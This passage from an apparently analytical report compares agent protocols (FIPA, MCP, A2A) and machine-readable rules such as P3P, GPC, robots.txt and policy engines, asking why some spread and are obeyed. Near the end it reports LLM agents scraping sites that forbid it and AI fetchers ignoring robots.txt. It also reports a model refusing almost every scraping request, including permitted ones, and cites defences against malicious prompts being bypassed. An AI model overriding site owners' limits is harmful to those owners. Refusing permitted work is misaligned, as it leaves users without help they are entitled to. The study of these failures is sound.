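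```
Weak incentives:   u < c < u + b × (N − 1)
Weak agents:       u + b × (N − 1) < c
```

Weak incentives can stop companies from adopting a standard that would benefit them all if they all adopted it, because none gains by adopting alone. If the agents themselves are weak, the standard is not worth its cost even if every company adopts it. Suppose agents can do so little with each connection that another adopter is worth only €500 to a company instead of €2,000. If all 100 companies adopt, each spends €100,000 and gets back €69,500, so companies would have been right to ignore the standard.

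More capable agents might raise the value of each connection back to €2,000. Universal adoption would then be profitable, but the first company to adopt would still lose €80,000. So even if Wooldridge and colleagues' account of the past is right, new standards could still stall.

Companies seem to have neglected the message standards more because they had little incentive to adopt them than because their agents were too weak. Their agents were good enough to bid or exchange claims, but the companies still kept their systems closed. Weak agents are a more plausible reason for the neglect of norms. This judgement rests on a handful of cases, and better evidence could overturn it.

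Agentcities could provide some evidence on whether the main obstacle was weak incentives or weak agents. Public funding helped to bring nearly 150 agent systems into one network, so nobody had to go first. If incentives had been the main obstacle, some of the network's services should have attracted regular users and kept them after the funding ended. If the agents were too weak, people would have stopped using them despite the network. Records of use would therefore be more informative than the number of systems that joined.

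It would also help to know why companies turned agents down. The smaller insurers that declined to join Acklin's network did so because they had too few claims, not because the agents couldn't do the job. Records of such decisions from a few dozen companies would be far more useful than another survey of specialists.

LLM agents provide a third test of whether weak agents or poor incentives were the main obstacle. If weak agents were, shared protocols should now spread even when they offer little to the first adopter. If incentives were, protocols that help a single adopter should spread first, and those that need many adopters should struggle. It is better to compare protocols that appeared at about the same time, for the same kind of agent, but differ in how much they benefit a company that adopts them alone. Comparing the 2020s with the 1990s would not separate the two explanations, because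 language models may also make it easier to connect software.

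## Why did MCP and A2A spread where FIPA had not?

Comparing MCP with A2A is close to the comparison needed to tell whether weak agents or weak incentives held FIPA back. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and Google published A2A five months later. Both protocols serve LLM agents, use ordinary web technology and have powerful backers, but MCP has spread much further. A developer with a single agent can benefit from MCP immediately, whereas A2A is useful only to someone who wants to connect two agents.

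### One question, sent two ways

Eon, a cloud data company, uses both protocols in Buzz, an assistant that answers questions about a company's systems. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) gives the example question "How many tasks ran successfully in the last seven days?" An assistant could send this question to a database through MCP or to another agent through A2A.

MCP divides the work between a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. The client sits inside the host and exchanges messages with the server, a program that gives access to a database or some other tool. The server lists its tools, with a plain-language description of each. For Eon's question, it might offer this invented one:

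```
name:         run_query
description:  Runs a read-only SQL query on the table task_log.
              Columns: task_id, status, finished_at.
input:        sql (text, required)
```

The host passes the description to the model along with the question. The model picks the tool and writes a query. The client then sends the query to the server in JSON-RPC, a simple format for asking another program to run a named function. Without its version and client details, the request looks like this:

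```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "run_query",
            "arguments": {"sql": "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM task_log
                                  WHERE status = 'success'
                                  AND finished_at >= CURRENT_DATE - 7"}}}
```

The server runs the query and returns a number, say 41,203, which the model turns into a sentence. The server never receives the original question, so the model had to infer that "ran successfully" meant a status of "success", and it could have been wrong.

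With A2A, the owner of an agent publishes an agent card at a fixed address on a website. The card gives the agent's name and skills, where to send messages and how to log in. The card for Eon's data agent lists a skill called "Semantic query", with this question as an example. Buzz's main agent reads the card, picks the data agent and sends it the question in plain language.

According to *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the data agent may then reply immediately or, if the work will take a while, create a task and return an identifier that Buzz can use to follow progress. The task can pause as *input-required* while the agent waits for more information, and it ends as *completed*, *failed*, *cancelled* or *rejected*. The data agent decides which tables to search and what counts as success. Schifter sorts Eon's connections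 by who decides what the data mean, which is the caller under MCP and the agent that receives the question under A2A.

### How they compare with FIPA

A2A is closer to FIPA than MCP is. An agent can reject an A2A task, just as a FIPA agent could answer a *request* with *refuse*, while an MCP tool cannot refuse a call. FIPA was mainly about conversations between agents, although its first specification included a part on connecting agents to other software, which is roughly what MCP does.

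| | FIPA | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Formally defined message types and a shared ontology | Plain-language tool descriptions and a schema for the inputs | Plain-language agent cards and messages |
| Transport | FIPA's own message service | JSON-RPC, over the web or within one computer | Mainly JSON-RPC over the web |
| Discovery | A directory on the agent platform | A settings file or a public registry | A card at a fixed web address, with no built-in directory |
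| Work before any benefit | Build an agent for the platform, agree on a vocabulary and find a partner that has done the same | Describe one existing function, or connect an application to somebody else's server | Publish a card, handle tasks and find another agent to connect |

MCP takes the least work to adopt. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 GitHub applications that use MCP servers and found that 81.1% relied on an official software development kit (SDK), so most developers didn't have to implement the protocol themselves.

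A2A takes more work. Schifter writes that an SDK can get two agents communicating in an afternoon, but that Eon needed a wrapper of about 400 lines to make the connection ready for production. Predoaia and colleagues used each protocol to build the same system, in which one agent coordinated three others that turned a written description into a software model and checked it. The MCP version was simpler overall, although it needed custom code to track conversations and tasks. A2A had this tracking built in but was substantially more complex to implement. Predoaia and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison covers a single, narrow scenario.

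### How much people use them

Downloads are the most impressive measure of MCP's use, but also the hardest to interpret. In July 2026 the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main SDKs. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, put the figure at over 400 million, a fourfold increase that year. These figures don't show how many people use MCP, because automated systems can download the same package many times a day.

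Servers are easier to count. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 21,643 in the public registry in August 2026. By 24 October the registry had 49,562 entries, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. Of these, 31,326 were active and gave a usable web address. Wang and colleagues contacted a random 1,000 of them that day and again a month later:

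| Response | 24 October | 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in a recognisable version of MCP | 626 | 549 |
| Asked for credentials | 292 | 275 |
| No connection, or a server error | 40 | 119 |
| Other | 42 | 57 |

At least 82% of the sampled servers still responded in November, either by answering or by asking for credentials. That is respectable for a registry with little vetting, but a server can respond even if nobody uses it.

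Evidence of production use is thinner. Digital Applied's *MCP Adoption Statistics 2026* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Stacklok, in which 41% of software organisations had MCP servers in limited or broad production. This figure replaced an earlier, unsourced one of 78%. Programmers account for much of the use. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Figures for what agents actually do are rare, but Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, gave one. Its director of AI strategy wrote in the July announcement that agents now made nearly 20% of Honeycomb's monthly interactive queries.

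The best count of A2A agents comes from *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), which searched 36.1 million web domains for agent cards and found 310 valid ones. This must be an undercount, because it leaves out private networks and probably many subdomains. The validity check also required fields from version 1.0 of A2A, so it may have excluded cards written for older versions, such as the 0.3 that Eon still uses.

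Even so, A2A is probably used far less than MCP. If the November sample is representative, about 17,000 listed MCP servers answered requests without credentials, more than 50 times the number of public A2A cards. The ratio is only a rough guide, because A2A has no equivalent of MCP's registry, where developers are invited to list their servers.

Lists of supporters suggest wider adoption of A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) announced in April that more than 150 organisations supported the protocol. That is about one supporter for every two public cards. But a company can support a standard, or build it into a cloud service, even if it is little used.

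Some companies do use A2A in their products. Huawei has made it the standard link between Celia, the assistant on its devices, and agents inside apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent's WeChat is integrating with Huawei's assistant and others so that people can ask these assistants to send messages and start calls. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use the protocol to connect workflows across their products, but gives no usage figures.

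### Did powerful backers make the difference?

The companies behind the new protocols avoided a long war between standards. IBM launched a rival, the Agent Communication Protocol, in March 2025, a month before Google launched A2A. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June, and IBM's protocol merged into A2A in August. On 9 December 2025 the Linux Foundation announced the Agentic AI Foundation, with MCP as one of its three founding projects, AlgeriaTech reports. A2A reached version 1.0 in March 2026 and joined the same foundation on 17 August. (Petrova and colleagues date both of these A2A milestones earlier, but the foundation's own dates are more reliable.)

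Companies that might have had to choose between incompatible standards therefore had one less reason to wait. But FIPA was also a neutral body backed by large companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all support A2A in their cloud services, yet it still trails far behind MCP. Such backing may be necessary, but it can't explain why MCP has done so much better than A2A.

### Did it help to reuse the web?

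FIPA developers had to learn a separate set of conventions for naming agents, finding them and delivering messages. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* that KQML and FIPA lacked internet-scale addressing and verifiable identity. MCP and A2A use existing web standards for most of this, as well as for encryption and logins.

Web services provide a precedent. In the early 2000s, companies could connect their software with SOAP for messages, WSDL for formal descriptions of services and UDDI for directories. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh et al., 2025) reports that such systems often suffered from complexity, brittle adapters and sprawling configuration. Many developers preferred REST, a style in which programs send ordinary web requests to web addresses. They could read a page of documentation and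 get a result within minutes, and REST became the usual way to offer a public web service.

MCP later added a central registry, which Petrova and colleagues compare to UDDI. The registry opened as a preview in September 2025, nearly ten months after the protocol's release, when there were already plenty of servers to list.

MCP was not always a good fit for the web, however. Until July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake, and many servers then had to store session data, which made it harder to spread requests across several machines. Removing sessions was among the changes developers had requested most, but MCP had passed 400 million monthly downloads before the redesign that did so. Reusing web standards probably made both protocols easier to adopt, but it doesn't explain the difference in their adoption.

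### Did plain language replace the ontology?

REST had also left meaning to plain-language documentation, but a human programmer had to read it and write the code. A language model can read a tool's description and call the tool straight away, without a committee first having to define "task" or "successful".

This also makes changes easier to handle. Kraishan found that 51.1% of MCP servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised between versions. A program written for the old tools might fail after such a change, but a model can often adapt by reading the new description. Eon also benefits from A2A in this way, since a customer can add an agent to Buzz without Eon releasing new code.

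Plain language may well be the main reason both protocols could succeed where FIPA failed. But A2A depends on it as much as MCP does, so it can't explain MCP's lead over A2A.

Formal vocabularies can spread too, if each adopter benefits. The Semantic Web effort, launched in the early 2000s, aimed to add machine-readable meaning to web pages so that agents could reason about them. Petrova and colleagues attribute its disappointing results mainly to incentives, because annotation was expensive and there was no business model to fund it. Schema.org offered a more modest vocabulary for things such as products, events and recipes. Search engines used the annotations to improve their listings, so a website owner could benefit without waiting for other websites to adopt it. By 2016, Schema.org annotations appeared on more than 31% of web pages.

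### Why A2A lags behind

MCP and A2A differ most clearly in what someone gains by adopting them alone. A programmer can write an MCP server and use it the same day, so the unilateral benefit in the adoption model already outweighs the effort, and servers published by other people add to it. An A2A agent is of no use until another agent calls it.

Many companies may not need A2A yet, even if they use a lot of agents. About 20 of the specialist agents in Buzz run inside one service, where an ordinary function call is enough. Eon turned to A2A when three kinds of agent had to run elsewhere. It owned two of them, and Schifter admits that custom connections would have worked for those. Eon needed a shared protocol only for the third kind, agents that customers might bring, because it will never see their source code. The auction house in Blanes was in the same situation, which is apparently still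 uncommon.

Developers can also use MCP in place of a separate protocol for coordinating agents. Predoaia and colleagues describe a growing tendency to do this, although MCP's designers intended it for tools. A company that already uses MCP may prefer to adapt it slightly rather than learn a second protocol.

Huawei's phones are an exception because they connect agents from different companies. Huawei decides which protocol its assistant will use, and app developers who want to reach its customers have good reason to follow. A dominant company can thus solve the problem of who adopts a protocol first. No FIPA member could ever offer outsiders as much in return for adopting FIPA's standard.

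This evidence supports the view that weak incentives held FIPA back, but doesn't prove it. A2A may have spread less than MCP because it is five months younger and harder to implement. Demand for connections between different owners' agents may also be so low that most companies would gain little from A2A even if everybody adopted it. Growth in A2A on platforms without a dominant company would be evidence against both the weak-incentive and low-demand explanations.

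### Where the work of supplying meaning went

Petrova and colleagues argue that the problems of each generation of agent systems follow from where it placed the work of coordinating agents. FIPA placed it in the platform, with its directories and conversation patterns, but these platforms fitted the web badly. The Semantic Web placed it in the data, through annotations that agents could reason about, but annotation took too much effort. LLM agents place it in the model, which infers meaning from ordinary text, and nobody can formally verify how a model will interpret a tool.

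The account of FIPA is slightly too simple, since its agents also needed shared ontologies, which are closer to data than to a platform. The loss of verifiability is also smaller than it sounds, because outsiders could never check the beliefs that FIPA's message definitions referred to. But a shared ontology gave both sides a written definition to appeal to. If two companies disagree about what counts as a successful task, a one-line tool description may not settle the dispute, and two models may interpret it differently.

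*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger objection, which is that MCP and A2A specify the format of messages but not their meaning. An agent can send a valid request for a flight to New York next Tuesday without making clear which airport it wants, so the receiver has to guess, ask or give up. The paper proposes an extra layer in which agents first agree on a schema (here, a list of what a booking requires) and then check each message against it.

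They tested this on two sets of ambiguous requests. On general-knowledge questions with several possible readings, Claude Sonnet got 35% right when it had to guess, 44% when it could ask for clarification in its own words, and 52% when it checked the question against a schema and asked about anything unclear. On flight bookings, the scores were 0%, 67% and 72%.

Fleming and colleagues then hid the schema's list of possible answers but kept the routine of checking and asking. Most of the improvement on general-knowledge questions disappeared, but the score on flights stayed at 72%. A model doesn't need a special vocabulary to notice that a passenger hasn't named an airline. Routine business may therefore need less shared meaning than the objection suggests, although real customers would answer less reliably than the program used in the test. Fleming and colleagues work for Cisco and are promoting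 their own design, so this partly unfavourable result is more credible.

Developers supply much of the missing meaning themselves. *Beyond Message Passing* compares 18 agent protocols and finds that most leave clarification and verification to prompts, wrappers and application code, which somebody has to maintain. Eon's data agent relies on what the company calls a semantic layer, a set of agreed tables, measures and definitions. The layer is much like an ontology, except that Eon doesn't need the rest of the industry to accept it.

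Eon also had to add information that A2A did not carry. The definition of "active customer" can vary by team and region, so the data agent needs to know who is asking. Eon put the user's identity into a field meant for tracking conversations, which works because Eon controls both ends of the connection. It wrote an extension that sends the database query, the sources and how current they are with each answer. Without these, a reader told that 41,203 tasks succeeded could not check the number.

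Some failures were harder to see. When a remote agent returned an error with no text, the software sometimes dropped the error, and Buzz's main agent answered from whatever information it already had. The user could get a made-up answer even when both sides had followed the message format.

### Connecting agents and restraining them

MCP's success shows that companies will adopt an agent standard that immediately benefits them, as a connection protocol does by giving them a new ability. Rules usually take abilities away, so MCP's success doesn't show that companies will accept limits on what their agents do, particularly if somebody else benefits.

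The protocols themselves contain few such limits. Xiong, Liu and colleagues, most of whom work for Microsoft, argue in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) that standardising how tools describe themselves is easier than standardising how far to trust them. They regard MCP as necessary for connecting systems but not sufficient for governing them. Majeed and colleagues found that MCP gives application developers no conventions for human oversight. A2A allows extensions, but *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) concludes that none of the four official examples addresses governance. That may be slightly harsh, since one of them, called Traceability, could presumably help with record-keeping.

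Access control is the main exception. MCP's maintainers report that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation, and more than a quarter of the servers that Wang and colleagues contacted required credentials. A login protects the company that installs it even if nobody else has one, so its popularity is little evidence that companies would adopt rules that mainly protect other people.

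A common protocol can still make rules easier to apply. Since the July 2026 revision, each MCP request sent over the web has to name the tool in a header, a label outside the main message. A company can therefore block a dangerous tool at a gateway without parsing the rest of the request. In Stein's study, the share of MCP tools that change something, rather than only read it, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, which makes such controls more useful.

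But new versions of even a popular standard take time to spread. In November 2026, 73% of the servers whose version Wang and colleagues could identify still answered only in an older version of MCP, which did not require the header. Of the 422 such servers they had identified in October and whose version they could check again a month later, only 27 had added the new one. Sixteen of the 27 were under a single domain, so one operator may have made more than half of these upgrades.

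## What happened to other machine-readable rules for software?

MCP spread because it let programmers do something new. Rules that restrain software have a different history, mostly on the web, where people have written machine-readable rules about how websites may use visitors' data and which pages crawlers may read. Companies have also written such rules for their own systems.

People can adopt rules like these, by publishing them, sending them or installing software for them, without whoever the rules are meant to restrain complying with them. A program that sends a malformed MCP request usually gets an error, but a website that receives a request not to track a visitor can track the visitor anyway, and the visitor will probably never know.

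### P3P and the cookie filter

The W3C published P3P, the Platform for Privacy Preferences, in 2002. Cover Pages (2002) described it as "a standardized set of multiple-choice questions" about a website's handling of personal data. The site's owner published the answers in XML, stating what data the site collected, why, who received them and how long the site kept them. A browser could compare the answers with its user's preferences and warn the user or block a cookie.

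Writing a full policy took some effort. Owners could also send a compact policy, a string of short codes, with each cookie. The code OUR, for example, meant that only the site and its agents received the data. P3P required a full policy behind every compact one.

Few website owners would have bothered to send compact policies without Microsoft. By default, versions 6 to 8 of its Internet Explorer browser rejected cookies from third parties, such as advertisers, if they came without a compact policy or with one that did not meet the browser's criteria. This gave owners a good reason to send a compact policy, whether or not it was true.

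In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them (34%). Some errors were typos, but others were hard to explain as accidents. Amazon's entire policy was the meaningless code AMZN, and Facebook's had at one point consisted of the word HONK. Internet Explorer ignored codes it didn't recognise and didn't check whether required ones were missing, so it accepted the cookies sent with about 98% of the faulty policies.

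Many site owners had copied their policies. Microsoft's support site recommended the string CAO PSA OUR to programmers whose cookies the browser was blocking. This string appeared 2,756 times in the sample, although it was invalid because it omitted the kind of data and how long the site kept them. Another string, from a blog post, appeared 4,360 times and contained no formal errors. Leon and colleagues looked for the privacy policies of 30 sites that used this second string. Half had no human-readable policy, and none of the other sites' policies properly matched the string.

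The 34% error rate is inflated by a few companies that ran many sites, and falls to 24% when counted by domain. Neither rate counts policies that were well formed but untrue. The full policy that P3P required was missing from 79% of the sites. Cranor and Egelman report in *P3P Deployment on Websites* that most full policies conflicted with the plain-language versions on the same sites, sometimes completely.

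A browser can't check what a website does with data on its servers, just as a buyer's agent could not check whether a FIPA agent believed its message. Somebody else would have had to punish websites for false policies. Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission had not acted against anyone over a machine-readable policy. The W3C's *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists all P3P specifications as retired.

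In August 2010, 48 of the 100 most visited websites were sending P3P compact policies, so by that measure P3P did quite well. Websites had adopted it because of Microsoft, but almost nobody had tried to make them comply with it.

### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track, proposed in 2009, required much less of everybody. A user switched on one setting, and the browser added the line `DNT: 1` to every request it sent to a website. Global Privacy Control (GPC), introduced about a decade later, works nearly the same way, using the line `Sec-GPC: 1`.

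*SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, reports that every major browser adopted Do Not Track but that it never had legal force. A website that honoured it gave up income from targeted advertising and gained at most some goodwill. Most websites ignored it. The W3C group standardising it closed in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in early 2025.

GPC is legally enforceable in some places. California's privacy law lets residents stop larger businesses from selling or sharing their data, and those businesses must treat a GPC signal as such a request. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case partly about ignoring these signals. Lists of the states that recognise such signals vary. *Technical Report* (2025) lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and New Jersey as of November 2025, while *SoK* omits New Jersey and adds Montana, Oregon and Texas.

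A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *g* be what a company gains in a year by ignoring the signal, *p* the chance that it incurs a penalty in that year, and *F* the size of the penalty. If the company cares only about money, it should honour the signal when:

```
p × F > g
```

Suppose a retailer earns $50,000 a year by selling the data of people who have opted out. With a penalty the size of Sephora's, the retailer should honour the opt-out signal if its yearly chance of being penalised is above about 4%. Under Do Not Track the penalty, *F*, was zero, so no amount of detection would have helped.

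For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites from addresses in California in 2025 to measure how many obey GPC. About a fifth of the sites they could load published a consent string, an advertising-industry code that shows advertisers whether a visitor has opted out. With GPC switched on, 46.6% of the sites with the older version of this code set it to "opted out", as did 47.2% of those with the newer version. Aziz and Wilson cite a study by Hausladen and colleagues that found only 15% for the newer version in April 2024, though the samples differ.

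Fewer than half is a poor result for a legal requirement, even if some of these sites were too small for the law to cover. Even on the sites that supported consent strings, 82.7% of the advertisers that Aziz and Wilson identified never received one. That figure may overstate the problem, because the browser also sends the GPC line directly to advertisers, who could act on it without any outsider noticing. But opting out, by any method, eliminated tracking pixels (invisible images that advertisers use to follow people) on only 5–7% of sites. Another 57–64% had fewer pixels than before, though some of that reduction may be chance, since advertising changes from visit to visit and the baseline was a single crawl.

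The comparison still favours the legal explanation. GPC is about as easy to send as Do Not Track was, websites have the same commercial reason to ignore it, and fewer browsers support it. Yet many sites respond to it. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) found that by November 2023, 1,350 websites in its sample mentioned opt-out signals in their privacy policies, and that much of the recent growth came from sites adding the phrase "global privacy control".

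Do Not Track lacked legal force, and the people who worked on it also never agreed on what "tracking" meant. California's law defines selling and sharing, so the statute provided some of the shared definitions that agent researchers had expected from an ontology.

Legal force may also achieve little if penalties are rare. European privacy law allows much larger fines than California's, but in the studies that Aziz and Wilson review, between 40% and 92% of websites set tracking cookies before visitors agreed. In the calculation above, *F* was very large, but *p* was apparently too small to worry many website owners.

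### robots.txt and the crawlers that read it

The owner of a website uses robots.txt, a plain text file dating from 1994, to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. This one keeps a site out of OpenAI's training data but lets it appear in ChatGPT's search results:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

Rules in robots.txt could hardly be much easier to write. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found a valid file on 75.8% of 11,100 popular landing pages, but only 12.7% of sites in the same data barred AI crawlers by name. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the files of 569 software start-ups and found only 18 (3.2%) that barred a crawler collecting training data. Start-ups want people to find them, and barring crawlers can reduce traffic. PPC Land (2026) cites research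 from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that did so lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks.

Mehri and colleagues point out that the official robots.txt standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Compliance is voluntary and depends heavily on the crawler's purpose.

Crawlers that collect training data have a fairly good record of obeying websites' rules, at least when big companies run them. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) describes a test with two websites, one that barred all crawlers with a single rule and one that barred AI crawlers individually by name. The test ran from September 2024 to March 2025. The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed, according to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025).

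The trouble is mostly with page fetchers, which load a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. OpenAI says that robots.txt governs its training and search crawlers, but that the rules "may not apply" to its fetcher, ChatGPT-User, because a person started the request. According to PPC Land, OpenAI took this position in December 2025, when it removed a promise of compliance from its documentation. Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own fetchers. Anthropic says that all its crawlers obey robots.txt.

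OpenAI's argument has some merit, since nobody expects a web browser to consult robots.txt. But a browser's user sees the page and its advertisements, while a chatbot's user may see only a summary. The companies also have more reason to fetch a page for a user than for training, because leaving one site out of a training set makes little difference to a model, while failing to open a page that a customer has just asked about makes the product look broken.

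Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested how AI services' fetchers behave by setting up websites and asking the services questions about them between September and November 2026. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers never requested it. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment does not show whether Anthropic's fetcher would have obeyed a ban. A fetcher that never requests the file can comply with a ban only by chance or by using a copy that another crawler has collected.

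The most alarming figures come from TollBit, which sells publishers a system for charging AI crawlers. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% in late 2024. Digiday reported that the figure was 30% by the last quarter of 2025. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* reports TollBit's finding that about 15% of identified page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. This figure covers a different group of bots and sites and seems to count fetchers rather than requests, so it doesn't show that compliance improved. ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name.

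LLM agents create a further problem because a user can tell one to scrape a website. *ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) gave six models a page-fetching tool and asked them to scrape 1,626 sites that prohibited it. With a plain instruction, five of the six almost never complied with the prohibition, and the sixth, Grok, complied 11% of the time. When the prompt included the full text of the site's rules, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each complied more than 70% of the time. When told to ignore the rules, Claude refused nearly every request, including 98.5% of requests to scrape sites that had no prohibition.

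Only 602 of these sites prohibited scraping in robots.txt. The other 1,024 prohibited it only in their terms of service, so a crawler that followed robots.txt but checked nothing else would still have scraped them. For the 602, a few lines of ordinary code that checked robots.txt before each fetch would have done better than any of the models.

Some website owners have stopped relying on crawlers' cooperation. On 15 September 2026, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, began blocking training crawlers and page fetchers by default on new domains' pages with advertisements. This is regimentation, much like the governors in an electronic institution, and it works only if Cloudflare can identify the bots. OpenAI's fetcher identifies itself, but xAI's presents itself as an ordinary browser, and Chen and colleagues traced its requests to more than a thousand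 networks. A default that targets known bots may therefore mainly block companies that openly identify theirs.

### Access rules inside one organisation

Companies also need rules about which employees and programs may do what in their own systems. A policy engine keeps these rules separate from the rest of the code. To find out whether a particular buyer may bid €180, the application sends a query to the engine, which checks the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The application then acts on that decision.

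XACML, which the standards body OASIS first approved in 2003, is a policy language written in XML. With its long identifiers shortened, the condition that a bid must not exceed the buyer's credit looks like this:

```
<Condition>
  <Apply FunctionId="double-less-than-or-equal">
    <Apply FunctionId="double-one-and-only">
      <AttributeDesignator Category="action" AttributeId="price"
                           DataType="double" MustBePresent="true"/>
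    </Apply>
    <Apply FunctionId="double-one-and-only">
      <AttributeDesignator Category="access-subject" AttributeId="credit"
                           DataType="double" MustBePresent="true"/>
    </Apply>
  </Apply>
</Condition>
```

The whole rule, with the parts that restrict it to buyers and bids, would be several times longer. In Cedar, a language that Amazon released as open source in 2023, the whole rule takes two lines:

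```
permit (principal in Role::"buyer", action == Action::"bid", resource)
when { context.price <= principal.credit };
```

Open Policy Agent (OPA), which the company Styra started in 2016, uses a language called Rego that is about as concise as Cedar but can express more. Amazon kept Cedar simple so that software can prove general facts about a set of rules, for example that none of them lets a buyer exceed its credit.

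Large organisations with complicated access rules, such as banks and government agencies, used XACML, but most programmers never adopted it. OPA became a common way to control what engineers may run on Kubernetes, the widely used system for managing software in data centres, and in 2021 it reached the highest maturity level of the foundation that hosts both projects. Companies keep their access rules private, so the evidence for all three languages is much weaker than for the web formats, and outsiders cannot calculate a compliance rate.

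Compliance is a much smaller problem inside one company. The company that writes the rules also runs the engine and owns the data that the rules protect. It benefits even if no other company uses the same language, and it can order its programmers to send every request through the engine. The programmers may forget, or write a rule that doesn't mean what they intended, but an employee who is wrongly blocked will soon complain to someone who can change the rule, an option the slow bank in the invented fish auction didn't have.

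XACML had all these advantages too, so it was probably used less widely partly because its rules took so much work to write. It was also a formal standard, which is of little use to a company that doesn't share its rules. The difference could instead be due to timing. By the time OPA appeared, many companies had split their applications into dozens of small services that all needed consistent rules, and OPA was free and worked with the tools they already used.

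### What separated success from failure

The table sets the cases against four factors. Unilateral benefit here is the benefit to whoever has to obey the rule.

| Format | Specification cost | Unilateral benefit | Party able to compel use | Consequences for violation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P | High for a full policy, almost nothing for a copied string | Cookies got through, even with a false policy | Microsoft, through its browser | None in practice for a false policy | Wide use on top sites, poor accuracy, retired |
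| Do Not Track | Very low | Almost none | None | None | In every major browser, mostly ignored |
| Global Privacy Control | Very low | Almost none | Some US states | Legal penalties, seldom applied | Just under half of sites with a consent string respond |
| robots.txt | Very low | Small for crawlers, negative for many page fetchers | None, except where a network blocks crawlers | Usually none | On three quarters of top sites, unevenly obeyed |
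| XACML | High | High | The company itself | The engine denies the request | Limited use, mostly in large organisations |
| OPA and Cedar | Moderate | High | The company itself | The engine denies the request | Wider use, especially of OPA |

Making rules easy to specify helps adoption but does very little for compliance. Do Not Track signals took almost no work to send, as robots.txt files do to write, but that gives a company no reason to obey a rule when obeying it loses money. Ease of specification seems to matter most when the other factors are already favourable, as they were for XACML.

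A powerful party can also compel the wrong thing. Microsoft got websites to send a string, but they could do that without changing how they handled data. California requires businesses to change what they do with data, which is harder to check but closer to what users want. The rules that worked best either benefited the company that had to follow them or carried a consequence that depended on its actual behaviour. Rules in a policy engine do both, while GPC carries only a consequence, and a weak one.

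It also matters whether anybody can see a violation, which the table does not show. A policy engine receives every request before anything happens. A website owner can find a forbidden visit in the server's logs if the crawler gives its real name. Nobody outside a company can watch it sell data, so researchers have to infer sales from consent strings and tracking pixels. In the penalty calculation, poor visibility lowers *p*, so even a large fine may deter few companies.

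This pattern comes from seven formats chosen with their histories already known, and other formats probably break it. The cases differ in several ways at once, so the table can't show how much each factor contributed. The comparison between Do Not Track and GPC comes closest to a fair test, but even there the law supplied a definition as well as a penalty. The web cases also involve companies whose income depended on doing what the rule forbade. Someone who deploys an LLM agent will often want it to obey, at least when the rule protects the deployer's own money or data. But when the rule protects somebody else, the deployer is in much the same position as a website that receives a GPC signal.

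## What governance layers are proposed for LLM agents, and what do they ask of developers?

Proposals for governing LLM agents differ mainly in how many parties have to cooperate. A company can install a policy engine by itself. A scheme for proving whom an agent represents also needs the party the agent deals with to check the proof. A market with its own rules and penalties needs every trader to accept them.

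The least demanding option is to leave the rules to the company that trains the model. In deliberative alignment, for example, a model learns to reason about a written safety specification before it acts. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites a related method that cut a measure of harmful behaviour by agents from 54% to 7% in one open model. Whoever deploys such a model doesn't have to write any rules, and no other company has to adopt a standard. But a seller can't check which rules a buyer's model learned, or whether it will still follow them under attack. The paper also cites Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 published defences against malicious prompts, most of them more than 90% of the time.

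### A refund that has to pass a gateway

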